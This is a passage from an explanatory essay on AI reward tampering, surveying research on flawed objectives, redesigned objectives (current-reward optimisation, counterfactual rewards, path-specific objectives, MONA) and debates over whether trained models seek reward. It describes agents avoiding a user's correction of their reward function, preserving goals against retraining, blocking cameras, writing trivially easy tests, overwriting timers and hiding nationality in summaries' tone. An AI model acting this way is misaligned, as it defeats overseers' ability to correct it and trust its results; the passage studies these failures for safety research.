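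The narrower claim is more useful, and the way to test it is to ask whether anyone could have written a better objective. Often they could, as with the Lego blocks, where Krakovna and colleagues list what was missing: the red block's top face should be above its bottom face, and the bottom face should line up with the top of the blue block. Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why it may be impossible or unwise for other variables:

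- There may be no proper ranking of the variable's values, as with political views.
- A ranking may exist, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it.
- The reward may be unenforceable. If the variable is the reward function itself, a modified function might no longer punish the agent for modifying it.
- The law may forbid it. Deliberately influencing the price of an asset, for example, may be market manipulation.
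- The designers may want separate roles, as when judges apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

Everitt and Hutter prove a result that seems to support the flaw argument. When an agent might feed its reward function false information, there is always a reward function that avoids the problem, provided that some fixed rule of behaviour reliably does the task. This function takes the whole history as input and gives reward only as long as the agent has followed that rule. They acknowledge that anyone who could write such a function could usually just program the rule, so a faultless objective may exist in principle without helping the person who has to write one. The method also fails if the agent replaces the reward function, because the old function then no longer determines the agent's reward.

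### What good behaviour shows about the objective

Even if influence on inputs shows that an objective is flawed, good behaviour doesn't prove that the objective is sound. The system may have an incentive to influence its inputs but be unaware of it or unable to act on it.

Suppose a company trains its recommender on last year's clicks and finds no sign of manipulation. It then runs 20 versions, each with its own users, and every month replaces the least accurate versions with copies of the most accurate. The objective is still accuracy. But if one version happens to drive away users whose clicks are hard to predict, its accuracy will rise and the company will now copy it. Krueger and colleagues describe offline training, on data the system cannot affect, as a common way to hide such incentives. They consider it potentially brittle if the developers don't know that it is hiding them.

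Greater capability can have the same effect. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designers wanted. A slightly wrong objective can therefore work for years and then fail after the algorithm is improved.

Developers could try to check directly whether the written objective differs from what they want. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes what the designer wants, the proxy objective the designer writes down, and what the system does. A system can pass a behavioural test, which compares its conduct with the designer's wishes, even when the written objective differs from both. The hidden performance functions of Leike and colleagues improve on this by expressing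 the designer's wishes in a form that a program can compare with the reward. Researchers can write these functions because the test worlds are tiny. If a company could write one for a news feed, it would presumably have used it as the training objective already.

### When the designer's means get into the objective

A flaw in an objective can also be too small to notice. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study reward functions that mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to something else.

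Their opening example is Alice, whose AI assistant learns her tastes by watching what she chooses. She picks vegetables over ice cream, perhaps because she enjoys vegetables more, or perhaps because she wants to be healthy even though she dislikes them. In the second case, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but if it mistakes the means for the end, it will serve her more vegetables.

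Marklund and colleagues use a world with three states to show how much damage this can do. The *common state* has a reward of 0, the *instrumental goal* −1, and the *terminal goal* a large reward, M. At each step the agent can move or stay. Moving out of the common state succeeds only with a small probability, ε. A move from the instrumental goal leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent returns to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward, so the agent should keep moving and accept the reward of −1 on each trip.

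With M = 100 and ε = 1/100, a round trip lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. Suppose the written reward function is right everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives +5 instead of −1 because people value being one step from success.

| What the agent does | True reward per step | Written reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps moving | (100 − 1) / 102 ≈ 0.97 | (100 + 5) / 102 ≈ 1.03 |
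| Reaches the instrumental goal and stays | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the written reward will stay one step from the goal forever, averaging −1 per step, which is the worst average possible in this world.

The general result uses the value of a state, V, which measures how much reward a person can expect to follow from it under the best policy, relative to the average. Marklund and colleagues say that a written reward function conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from a change of scale and a constant, it equals

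(1 − β) × true reward + β × V

with β above 0 and at most 1. They prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, the agent ends up with the worst possible average once M is large enough and ε small enough. With the numbers above, a mixture containing 3% value is already enough.

Such mixtures can arise without carelessness. In a common method of learning rewards from people, a person compares two short stretches of behaviour, and the method assumes that the choice depends only on the rewards within each stretch. But people also consider what each stretch is likely to lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people do this, and each stretch is a single step from the same starting state, the method learns V plus a constant, given unlimited data. In the three-state world with ε = 1/100, this leads to the worst outcome whenever M is above about 1.01. With longer stretches,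 the method learns a blend of reward and value instead.

This is a very clear case for the flaw argument. The agent tampers with nothing, and a better optimiser would only get stuck more reliably. The fault is in the reward function, which uses something people wanted only as a step as an input to the score. But the result also gives reason to doubt that careful specification is enough, because an error of a few per cent can turn the best outcome into the worst.

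How often this happens outside the example is less certain. The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition to be too strict for real reward functions. They suggest that the danger arises where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and promising but unrewarding ones are easy to revisit. The best evidence they cite is a 2018 experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a learned reward function. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but the learned function rewarded it for getting to the top rung, and it stayed there.

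Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who might wash their hands over and over. A human therapist asks the patient to hold off for a minute, then for gradually longer. A reward function learned from therapists' transcripts would probably reward the short abstentions. A cured patient would generate no more reward, so the AI could get the most by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. The researchers expect that a well-intentioned provider would notice and fix this, but might then find the system repeating some other step.

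## Objectives redesigned so that influencing their inputs does not pay

A standard agent in the grid with rocks and diamonds flips a setting because its later rewards depend on that setting. Everitt and Hutter do not expect isolation or encryption to keep the settings out of reach as agents become more capable. They propose changing what the agent maximises so that it gains nothing by altering the settings, even though it can still reach them.

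### Judging the future by today's reward function

At time k, a standard agent picks the plan with the highest expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

The sum runs over all later steps t. Sₜ is the state of the world at step t, and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that step, which in the grid means the two settings. Current-reward-function optimisation replaces this with

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Only the subscript on Θ changes. The agent predicts the states each plan would produce, scores them all with the current reward function, and takes the first action of the best plan. At the next step it does the same with whatever reward function is then current. Everitt and Hutter trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code.

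The settings in the grid start at +1 for rocks and −1 for the diamond. A standard agent earns 3 per step by flipping the diamond setting and delivering everything. Scored with the starting settings, that plan is worth only 2 − 1 = 1 per step, while delivering just the two rocks is worth 2. An agent scored this way therefore gains nothing by flipping the setting. But it still aims to deliver rocks, and whether the user gets to correct it depends on how it plans for its own later actions.

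One version of the agent accounts for the fact that its later actions will follow whatever reward function is then in force. It works backwards from the last step, calculating what it would do at each step under each possible reward function. If it passes the user, the user corrects the settings and the agent then delivers the diamond, which is worth −1 per step under the current function. If it walks around the user, it delivers both rocks, which are worth 2 under the current function. So it avoids the user, keeps off the setting tiles and gathers rocks, which the designers would score at −2 per step. The agent has no reason to inflate its reward, but it has a strong reason to stop the user from correcting a wrong reward function. Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that agents would generally preserve their goals so that their future actions keep serving those goals.

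The other version plans as if it would follow today's reward function forever, whatever happens to the settings. Passing the user then makes no difference to a plan's score, so a detour around the user is wasted effort. In the grid, the user stands next to the agent's starting tile, so the agent passes the user as it sets off to fetch rocks. The user corrects the settings, and the agent then delivers the diamond as intended. This works partly because of the layout. The agent has no reason to avoid or seek correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would deliver the rocks.

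Both versions can change course partway through a task. For example, an agent might push rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds.

Everitt and Hutter prove what these agents stand to gain under explicit assumptions:

- The reward function is private, so nothing in the world reacts to it directly. If other agents could read it, an agent might gain by adopting a reward function that made it look cooperative.
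- Rewards depend on the state of the world and not on what the reward function later becomes.
- For the version that plans ahead, the reward function also carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

Given these, the agent that plans for changes to its reward function can gain only by preserving it, and the agent that ignores such changes gains nothing by influencing it. Everitt and Hutter think the choice between them depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. They also suggest that some common algorithms may behave like one of these agents without anyone having chosen that. Q-learning values an action on the assumption that the best available actions will follow, so it may naturally ignore later changes to the reward function. Some variants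 of SARSA, which values an action by what the agent actually does next, may naturally plan for them.

### A test with trained networks

These proofs concern optimal agents and assume someone has built one that maximises the new sum. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that building such an agent is easiest when it can simulate the future and knows its own reward function. Most reinforcement learning uses neither a simulation nor a known reward function, and learns from rewards as they arrive.

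Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, adapted the idea to such learners by filtering the experiences they train on. Their program first uses a batch of experiences free of reward hacking to learn to estimate how much reward a policy will bring. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the program trains two copies of the learner, one with the experience and one without. It simulates both resulting policies and scores them with its current estimate. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the program discards the experience.

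They tested this on a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The standard learner exploited the switch, while the filtered learner rejected the experiences that led towards pushing rocks and did about as well as a learner trained on the true reward. Results were similar in three other grids and three simulated robot tasks, although the checks made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

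This is good evidence that judging changes by current values can work outside a diagram. But the learner in this grid starts out valuing diamonds, whereas the agent in the original grid starts out valuing rocks. In the original grid, the same filter would presumably reject the user's correction, because learning from it would lower the score as judged by the agent's current estimate. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated starting estimate can entrench bad preferences. In the grid where they varied the amount of starting data, the filter did no better than the standard learner when it had no starting data.

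They also prove that if the estimate is never further than ε from the return the designers intended, the filter never accepts an experience that would lower the intended return by more than 2ε. The method does not ensure that ε is small. When the researchers removed the filter and froze the reward function learned from the starting data, the learner matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In one of the others, it exploited errors in the frozen function and its true performance collapsed. Freezing a reward function stops the agent from tampering with it, but the agent can still exploit any errors it contains.

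### Learning the reward function the user intended

Another approach lets the agent plan for corrections without giving it a reason to resist them. In direct learning, the agent maximises the expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θ*)

where Θ* is the reward function the user intends. The agent doesn't know Θ*. It assigns a probability to each possibility and revises these by Bayes' rule as the user provides data. It cannot change Θ*, because what the user intends was settled before the agent acted. The best-known example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and an agent work towards the same rewards but only the person knows what they are.

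Suppose the agent in the grid thinks the user is equally likely to want the diamond and no rocks, or the rocks and no diamond. If it delivers the diamond straight away, it expects a reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 per step. If it delivers both rocks, it expects 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0. If it visits the user first, it finds out what the user wants and can deliver that, so it expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. It therefore goes to the user as soon as possible. Stepping on the setting tiles would change the settings but reveal nothing about what the user wants, so the agent gains nothing by it.

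The calculation has to include what the agent would learn while carrying out a plan. Everitt and Hutter warn against programming the agent to form a best guess from the data so far and score every plan with that guess. In this example, such an agent would see no value in the visit.

The agent also has to know which data to trust. It can't learn this itself, because it never observes the intended reward and so can't check which signals correlated with it. The designers must therefore supply a formula for how likely each piece of data would be under each possible Θ*. A common choice assumes that people act more or less rationally to get what they want, but this doesn't describe data that the agent has corrupted. If the formula is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

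Counterfactual reward functions avoid that formula. The designers choose a fixed safe policy that has little influence on the user, and the agent maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θ̃ₜ)

Here Sₜ is still what really happens, but Θ̃ₜ is the reward function that *would have been* in force at step t if the agent had followed the safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user changes the settings, it can predict that the user would have set diamonds to +1 and rocks to −1. Whatever the agent has done to the real settings, it scores delivering the diamond at 1 per step, delivering the rocks at −2, and delivering everything at −1, so it delivers the diamond.

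The prediction is only as good as the agent's knowledge of how users make corrections, and users must make them the same way in the imagined world as in the real one. The method can also make an agent ignore a correction that its own behaviour provoked. Suppose the agent blocks a doorway with rocks and the user changes the reward function to forbid this. If the agent had stayed beside the user, it would never have blocked the doorway and the user might never have thought of the rule, so the agent may ignore it. As a safeguard, Everitt and Hutter suggest that the agent should plan as if nobody will ever change its learning procedure, so that it has no reason to stop users from replacing the procedure when it causes trouble.

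Both methods leave the agent with an incentive to gather information. This is usually welcome, since it is why the direct learner visits the user. But an agent could also learn more by interrogating the user forcefully, and neither objective rules that out. The agent that ignores changes to its reward function has no such incentive, but it also doesn't account for the user wanting something different later, so it may take less care to avoid side effects.

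The same counterfactual approach can be applied to systems that only answer questions. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues describe a program that predicts a company's share price and is rewarded for accuracy. If enough people trust it, a prediction that the shares will soon be worthless could bankrupt the company and so come true. Stuart Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle" is instead rewarded for how accurate its answer would have been if nobody had read it, so its effect on readers cannot improve its score.

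### Keeping false observations out of the reward

An agent with a secure reward function can still feed it false information. In the version of the grid with fake diamonds, the agent covers its view with fakes and collects reward for them. The remedy from the previous section was to reward the agent only for following a fixed rule of behaviour. Here the rule would be to move one step up, one step right and then stop, which designers could just as easily program directly.

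Bill Hibbard proposed a more practical remedy in 2012. Instead of calculating reward from the latest observation, the designers calculate it from the agent's belief state, which is its internal summary of what it has learned about the world:

Σ R(Bₜ; Θ) instead of Σ R(Oₜ; Θ)

Here Oₜ is the observation at step t and Bₜ is the belief state. Suppose the agent sees four fake diamonds and the goal area contains no real ones. A reward based on the observation is 4. If the belief state correctly records that the diamonds are fake, a reward based on it is 0.

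The remedy works only if the belief state stays accurate while the view is false. One reason to expect this in the grid is that the agent's predictive model learns to predict what the agent will see next, and if the agent picks up a fifth fake, all the fakes disappear and the real scene comes back. A model that had lost track of the real diamond would then predict wrongly. If the agent could never see the real scene again, training would not reward the model for keeping track of it.

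Belief-based rewards also create a new input, the predictive model itself. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the second model replaced the first and the reward function stayed the same, the agent would start to pursue the opposite outcome. An agent that plans for such changes may gain by preserving its predictive model, even if that means resisting useful retraining. If the reward function is fixed and the model is private, an agent gains nothing by influencing its model when it plans as if the current one will always be in use.

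The reward function must also decode the beliefs correctly, which may be difficult when they are the internal numbers of a neural network. If it decodes some incorrectly, the agent can score well by getting into a belief state that the function wrongly counts as success.

Opryshko and colleagues found a related difficulty in a grid where the agent waters tomatoes. A bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato, and the standard learner goes to it. Their filter prevented this only when they gave it a model that tracked which tomatoes were really wet. They compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where their body is. The experiment supports basing reward on the real situation rather than appearances, but the researchers supplied the accurate beliefs, which are the hardest part to obtain.

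### Counting only the approved routes

Path-specific objectives apply the same approach to any input that designers want an agent to leave alone. The designers first decide which variable is delicate (Z), such as a reader's opinions, and choose a default action, such as showing a neutral post. For each possible action, the agent calculates what the objective would be if the action had all its other effects but left the delicate variable as it would have been under the default:

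- standard objective: U(a, Z under a)
- path-specific objective: U(a, Z under the default action)

U(a, Z) is the expected value of the objective when the agent takes action a and the delicate variable has the value Z.

For example, suppose a neutral post leads to 10 clicks over the following week. A polarising post gets 3 more because readers find it interesting, which is the intended route, and another 5 because it changes their opinions so that they click more. A post that closely matches readers' interests gets 4 more than the neutral post and doesn't change their opinions.

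| Post | Standard objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10 | 10 |
| Polarising | 10 + 3 + 5 = 18 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| Closely matched | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 + 4 = 14 |

An agent with the standard objective shows the polarising post, and one with the path-specific objective shows the closely matched post. The second agent gets fewer clicks because it does not try to gain clicks by influencing the readers' opinions.

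Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals are special cases of this method. Current-reward-function optimisation treats the reward function as the delicate variable and holds it at its present value. Counterfactual reward functions instead use the value it would have had under a safe policy. A recommender design in *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, calculates reward from a frozen model of the user's preferences. Designers can also use a rule for how the delicate variable normally develops, such as a slow drift towards the topics a reader already likes. The substituted value must not depend on the agent's action, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence the variable.

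An agent of this kind can still respond to the delicate variable. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person stayed on the path, so it sees no benefit in pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in for another reason, it takes the short way. When the researchers made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then deliberately used the empty path.

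### Routes that the data cannot separate

The table separates the 3 extra clicks that come from interest from the 5 that come from changed opinions, but real data might not. If everyone who sees the polarising post also changes their opinions, the data will show 18 clicks and never the 13 expected without that change. A prediction model could fit those data equally well by attributing all 8 extra clicks to interest. The path-specific score for the polarising post would then be 18, and the redesign would have no effect.

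*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) develops this objection with the example of a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players. The company wants players to buy expensive items. A new player who loses to someone with a flashy mace comes to overrate maces, but also learns how to use one. To remove the manipulation, a designer has the system predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the items had not changed. The system then has to predict what someone would buy after learning to use a mace without coming to overrate it, and in the example no such player exists. If the system has learned to predict purchases from players' skill with a mace, it will still predict that they will buy one, and will keep choosing the same opponents.

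The designer could treat skill as delicate too, but learning to play is a legitimate reason to buy something, and other variables may also be correlated with the player's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments cannot identify these path-specific effects without further assumptions, except within a single time step. Designers can calculate the effects in a simulation, where they can set each variable separately, so the method is easier to apply to a simulated grid than to a person.

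### Influence without an incentive

Even a correctly calculated path-specific objective doesn't prevent influence. Suppose the closely matched post in the table gained only 2 clicks instead of 4. The path-specific agent would then compare 13 with 12 and show the polarising post. Readers' opinions would change just as much as under the standard objective. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar case, in which the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them.

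They therefore say that the method makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives rough or random handling. The code that calculates a reward may be stable in this sense. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable too, because people are already exposed to many conflicting influences, but they know of no way to prove it.

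Their own experiment involves a variable that isn't stable. They tried three ways of setting the substituted preferences in the simulated recommender described earlier. All three slowed the drift in users' preferences compared with the ordinary objective, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But the preferences still drifted, because the simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see.

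### Approval in place of later rewards

A more recent redesign doesn't require anyone to list the delicate variables. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to maximise only

reward for this step + approval for this step

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing the outcome. An ordinary agent can gain by using one step to interfere with how a later step is scored, but the new agent gets no credit for that later score. In a causal influence diagram, it has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward.

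In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the researchers scored by how many of those tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests. It scored higher than the model trained with the new objective, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests. In another experiment, an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that planned many steps ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score twice, but the redesigned agent did not block the camera.

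The benefit disappears if the approval depends on outcomes. In a third task, a model summarised loan applications without stating the applicant's nationality, and the summary was then used to decide on the loan. The researchers had made nationality useful for predicting the right decision. When they based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from the summary, the summaries began to convey nationality through their tone.

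Heath (2026) reproduced the camera experiment in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* and found reward hacking in 91.5% of cases with ordinary reinforcement learning and in none with the redesign. Heath then replaced the original approval signal, which was calculated from a policy known to behave well, with a learned one. The agent still didn't hack, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, down from 99.9%. A useful agent must therefore avoid interference and also have an overseer who can recognise a good step in advance.

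The overseer is also an input, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues note that the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well. The method does nothing about flattery that succeeds in a single reply. They accept that it may also reduce performance, because the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. They claim only that reinforcement learning no longer encourages plans to interfere with later rewards. A model that learned to make such plans in another part of its training might still do so.

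## The view that the training method decides

An objective affects most trained networks only through the updates it causes during training, and each update depends on what the network has just done. People who hold the third view conclude that nobody can tell from the objective alone whether a system will influence its inputs. Most of the redesigns in the previous section assume instead that an agent will maximise the objective its designers write down.

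### What reward does to a network

The best-known case for this view is Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner starts with someone eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the person's brain, which then strengthens the thoughts and habits that led to the reward, such as noticing that the pizza shop is nearby or reaching for a wallet at the till. None of these is about reward, so the person becomes keener on going out for pizza but not on reward itself. If they had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", the brain would have strengthened that thought too, and enough repetitions might produce someone who cares about reward for its own sake.

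The same reasoning applies to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot's network has just run, such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it". If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but this would only make it more likely to press the button again. Turner sees no reason for the robot to press it, because training has never strengthened any computation aimed at the button.

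Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward. Turner predicts that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that mainly value reward for its own sake, and says that a reward function serves to shape the network, not to state how good different outcomes are. The copy of the essay on Turner's website has the more cautious wording that reward "does not automatically describe the values of the trained AI".

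Turner rejects the objection that training should produce reward-seeking policies because it selects for high reward, pointing out that evolution selected animals for spreading their genes without producing animals that aim to do so. Selection for reward is also selection for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Agents that seek reward, the goal or red things all score the same, so training doesn't favour the one that seeks reward.

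Some algorithms come with a proof that they converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that if such a proof applied to people, their brains would force them to cross the world for cocaine, even if they didn't want to. The proofs require the learner to try everything, but a real robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Like Omohundro, Turner expects a capable agent to preserve its goals. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish would not press the button, because pressing it would make the robot care about buttons instead.

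In a 2023 note, Turner restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which make well-rewarded actions more likely without using a model to predict what each action will lead to. The prediction also depends partly on what the agent gets a chance to try. If the robot hits the button by accident early in training, the update will make it hit the button again, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand what pressing it would do.

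Even if Turner is right, training can still teach a system to change an input, because the system can learn a habit without having a goal behind it. A recommender can learn to drive away users with varied tastes by boring them, even if nothing in the network represents accuracy. An agent might also interfere with its reward for some reason other than wanting it. In a footnote to Turner's essay, the researcher Quintin Pope says an AI would probably want control of the reward button to stop people from changing its values. Pope classes this as seeking power, not reward, but the agent would still end up controlling the button.

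### Predictors that leave the world alone

Pope applies similar reasoning to prediction. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 extensively to reduce its loss at predicting the next piece of text. If this had given GPT-3 a general aim of keeping its loss low, it should choose trivially predictable text when asked to pick its own training data. Pope observes that it doesn't. Similarly, the human visual cortex learns to reduce prediction error and can influence how the body moves, yet people do not spend all day in dark rooms where nothing unexpected happens.

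In answering Russell's claim that optimisation pushes forgotten variables to extremes, Pope also mentioned that a neural network's parameters mostly stay moderate. Pope rightly called this point mostly irrelevant, since Russell's claim is about variables in the world. The GPT-3 example is better because it suggests that heavy training on a score does not automatically give a model the goal of improving that score by other means. But GPT-3 learned from an archive and never chose its own training data, so no update could have rewarded it for choosing easy text. A model that chose its own data during training might behave differently.

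Halberstadt (2021), in *The evaluation function of an AI is not its aim*, considers whether a vastly improved GPT-3 might work out that its texts come from the internet, then hack the internet to make every article identical, which would make its predictions perfect. Halberstadt at first thought this could happen, but came to think it very unlikely, because hacking would not improve the predictions until the model did it very well, so training would not reward the small steps leading up to it.

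The model might still know how to hack, since it would have to predict essays about hacking, but Halberstadt argues that training gives it no straightforward way to acquire the desire to. He doesn't rule this out, and he warns that a model could pick up other goals that happened to go with good predictions. So he thinks it is a mistake to try to make AI safe by writing an evaluation function that perfectly reflects what people want.

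The argument works when partial influence over an input earns nothing, but for many inputs it earns something. The recommender in the football example has 1,000 users and an accuracy of 75%. If one user with varied tastes leaves, accuracy rises to about 75.015%. Each further departure adds slightly more than the last, until accuracy reaches 90%. A system could raise its accuracy this way one user at a time, provided that its training can detect such small gains and credit them to the right behaviour.

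### Policies that score best and policies that training finds

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, accepts Turner's main claim but thinks it is less reassuring than it seems. Gao distinguishes the training algorithm, which searches for policies that score well, from the policy it finds. The policy need not aim at reward, and Gao even argues that it couldn't. Once the computer that runs the training is part of the agent's world, that world contains a program that computes a number, a place in memory that stores it, and transistors that carry it, but nothing that is simply "the reward".

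A policy can get a high score by changing the world as the designers intended. It can also tamper with the scoring by rewriting the program, overwriting the memory or making a transistor misfire, and Gao argues that the policies with the very highest scores do this. In every case the policy acts on some ordinary fact about the world, so a policy that tampers doesn't have to value reward.

Gao thinks that whether training finds such a policy depends on how powerful the training algorithm is, how easy the tampering is, and which policies the algorithm tends to favour. Gao compares this to a person who knows that electrodes in the brain would produce enormous reward. The brain's reward circuitry is a fairly crude training algorithm. It cannot push the person towards electrodes the person has never experienced, so the person can plan to avoid them. Once the electrodes are in, the circuitry quickly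 makes the person want to keep them. Addiction shows that the circuitry can sometimes overcome a person's plan to stay away.

One reader replied that updates can reinforce tampering only if the policy has already tampered. A training update uses only the feedback on what the system did, not the feedback it would have received for something else. The reader thought that, even for a powerful algorithm, arguments from the best possible score were weak because they ignore whether the policy ever tampers during training. Gao answered that not every algorithm works by making small changes to the current policy. An extreme one could have its own model of the world and choose which policies to try. The simplest policy that fits the training might also be one whose goal concerns a place in memory, although the reader was sceptical of arguments from simplicity.

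Training can reinforce tampering only if the policy sometimes tampers, but in a long run of training, very rare attempts may be enough. As a rough calculation, suppose tampering is rewarded enough that each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.1. A policy that starts by tampering in 1% of its attempts will do so in half of them after about 48 rounds. If it starts at one attempt in 10,000, this takes about 97 rounds, so making the behaviour a hundred times rarer only doubles the number of rounds needed. If the policy never tampers, the odds stay at zero however long training lasts. Geodesic (2026) describes a similar "rich-get-richer" effect in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, where the solution a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it tries first.

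### Two meanings of reward hacking

By 2025 language models were often cheating on their tasks, and people asked Turner whether this refuted the earlier essay. He replied in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) that "reward hacking" had covered two kinds of behaviour since Amodei and colleagues defined the term in 2016. In *reward optimisation*, a system tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the maximum. In *specification gaming*, it finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, for example by writing a program that contains the expected answer to each test when it should have written a general one.

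Turner says that people have observed almost entirely specification gaming, which the 2022 essay was not about. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials as support for his prediction. He also accepts that researchers cannot reliably test whether a system chose an action because it would maximise reward, since different motives can lead to the same behaviour.

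A model's written reasoning does not settle whether it values reward for its own sake. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AIs think. It may also want reward as a step towards something else, or value reward for its own sake. The 2022 essay argued against only the last of these possibilities. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about OpenAI's model o3 after training focused on capabilities: "we can't tell what it is".

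Turner does withdraw one argument. He had reasoned that reward seeking could become a system's main goal only if it took hold early in training, when the system would not yet have a concept of reward. This seems to fit people, who come to care about friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system. But a language model is trained on a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so it already has that concept. Turner says he was picturing a robot with a reward button and did not yet understand language models well.

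He now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, and gives three reasons:

- Models read that clever AIs always try to get reward. Later they recognise themselves as clever AIs and may act accordingly.
- It has turned out to be easier than he expected to give a language model particular priorities. Someone could probably create a reward optimiser on purpose, perhaps just by telling the model to put reward first.
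- Since models already know about reward, some of their thinking may already be aimed at it, and training can strengthen that thinking.

Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimiser spontaneously, and he has set out what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication that shows a system meeting all of these conditions:

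- When it has to choose between more reward without the finished task and the finished task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied situations.
- The behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning, and not from instructions to maximise reward or from training on examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

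To refute the further prediction about the cause, a result would have to meet those conditions and also show that the model was not just acting out stories about bad AI. Researchers could show this by getting the same result from a model that had never read about AI, by reliably removing that stereotype from a model and finding that the behaviour remains, or with a credible analysis that traces the behaviour to the training alone.

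These tests are useful because they show what a system does when getting reward differs from doing the task. But a system could fall well short of the standard they set and still act on its reward inputs. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the essay described a model that was told to make a program run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. The reader thought this looked more like reward optimisation than specification gaming, and doubted that the distinction was natural. Another reader replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, much like a camera, so the model had interfered at an earlier point in the chain than the reward itself. If so, much of what Turner calls specification gaming could be reward-input tampering, and his evidence that models do not seek reward would not be evidence that they leave its inputs alone.

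Other readers asked whether the distinction matters in practice. One argued that a model that does whatever would raise the original reward function's output behaves just like a true reward optimiser, unless it gets a chance to overwrite the number in memory. Another replied that developers who expect a true reward optimiser should put more effort into securing the reward function and worry less about the model acquiring some other goal. This seems right about protecting the reward number, but developers have to protect raters and timers whichever kind of model they expect.

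Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) describes a common usage in which the term means undesired behaviour that scores highly under the reward function used in training. Identifying reward hacking by that definition requires knowing how the developers trained the model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) instead groups together motives such as wanting reward or wanting developers to select the model for deployment, and excludes a rote habit of writing in the answers to faulty tests. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Redwood Research describes current misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like that of a model aiming to perform well in training and evaluation.

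### When seeking reward pays better than doing the task

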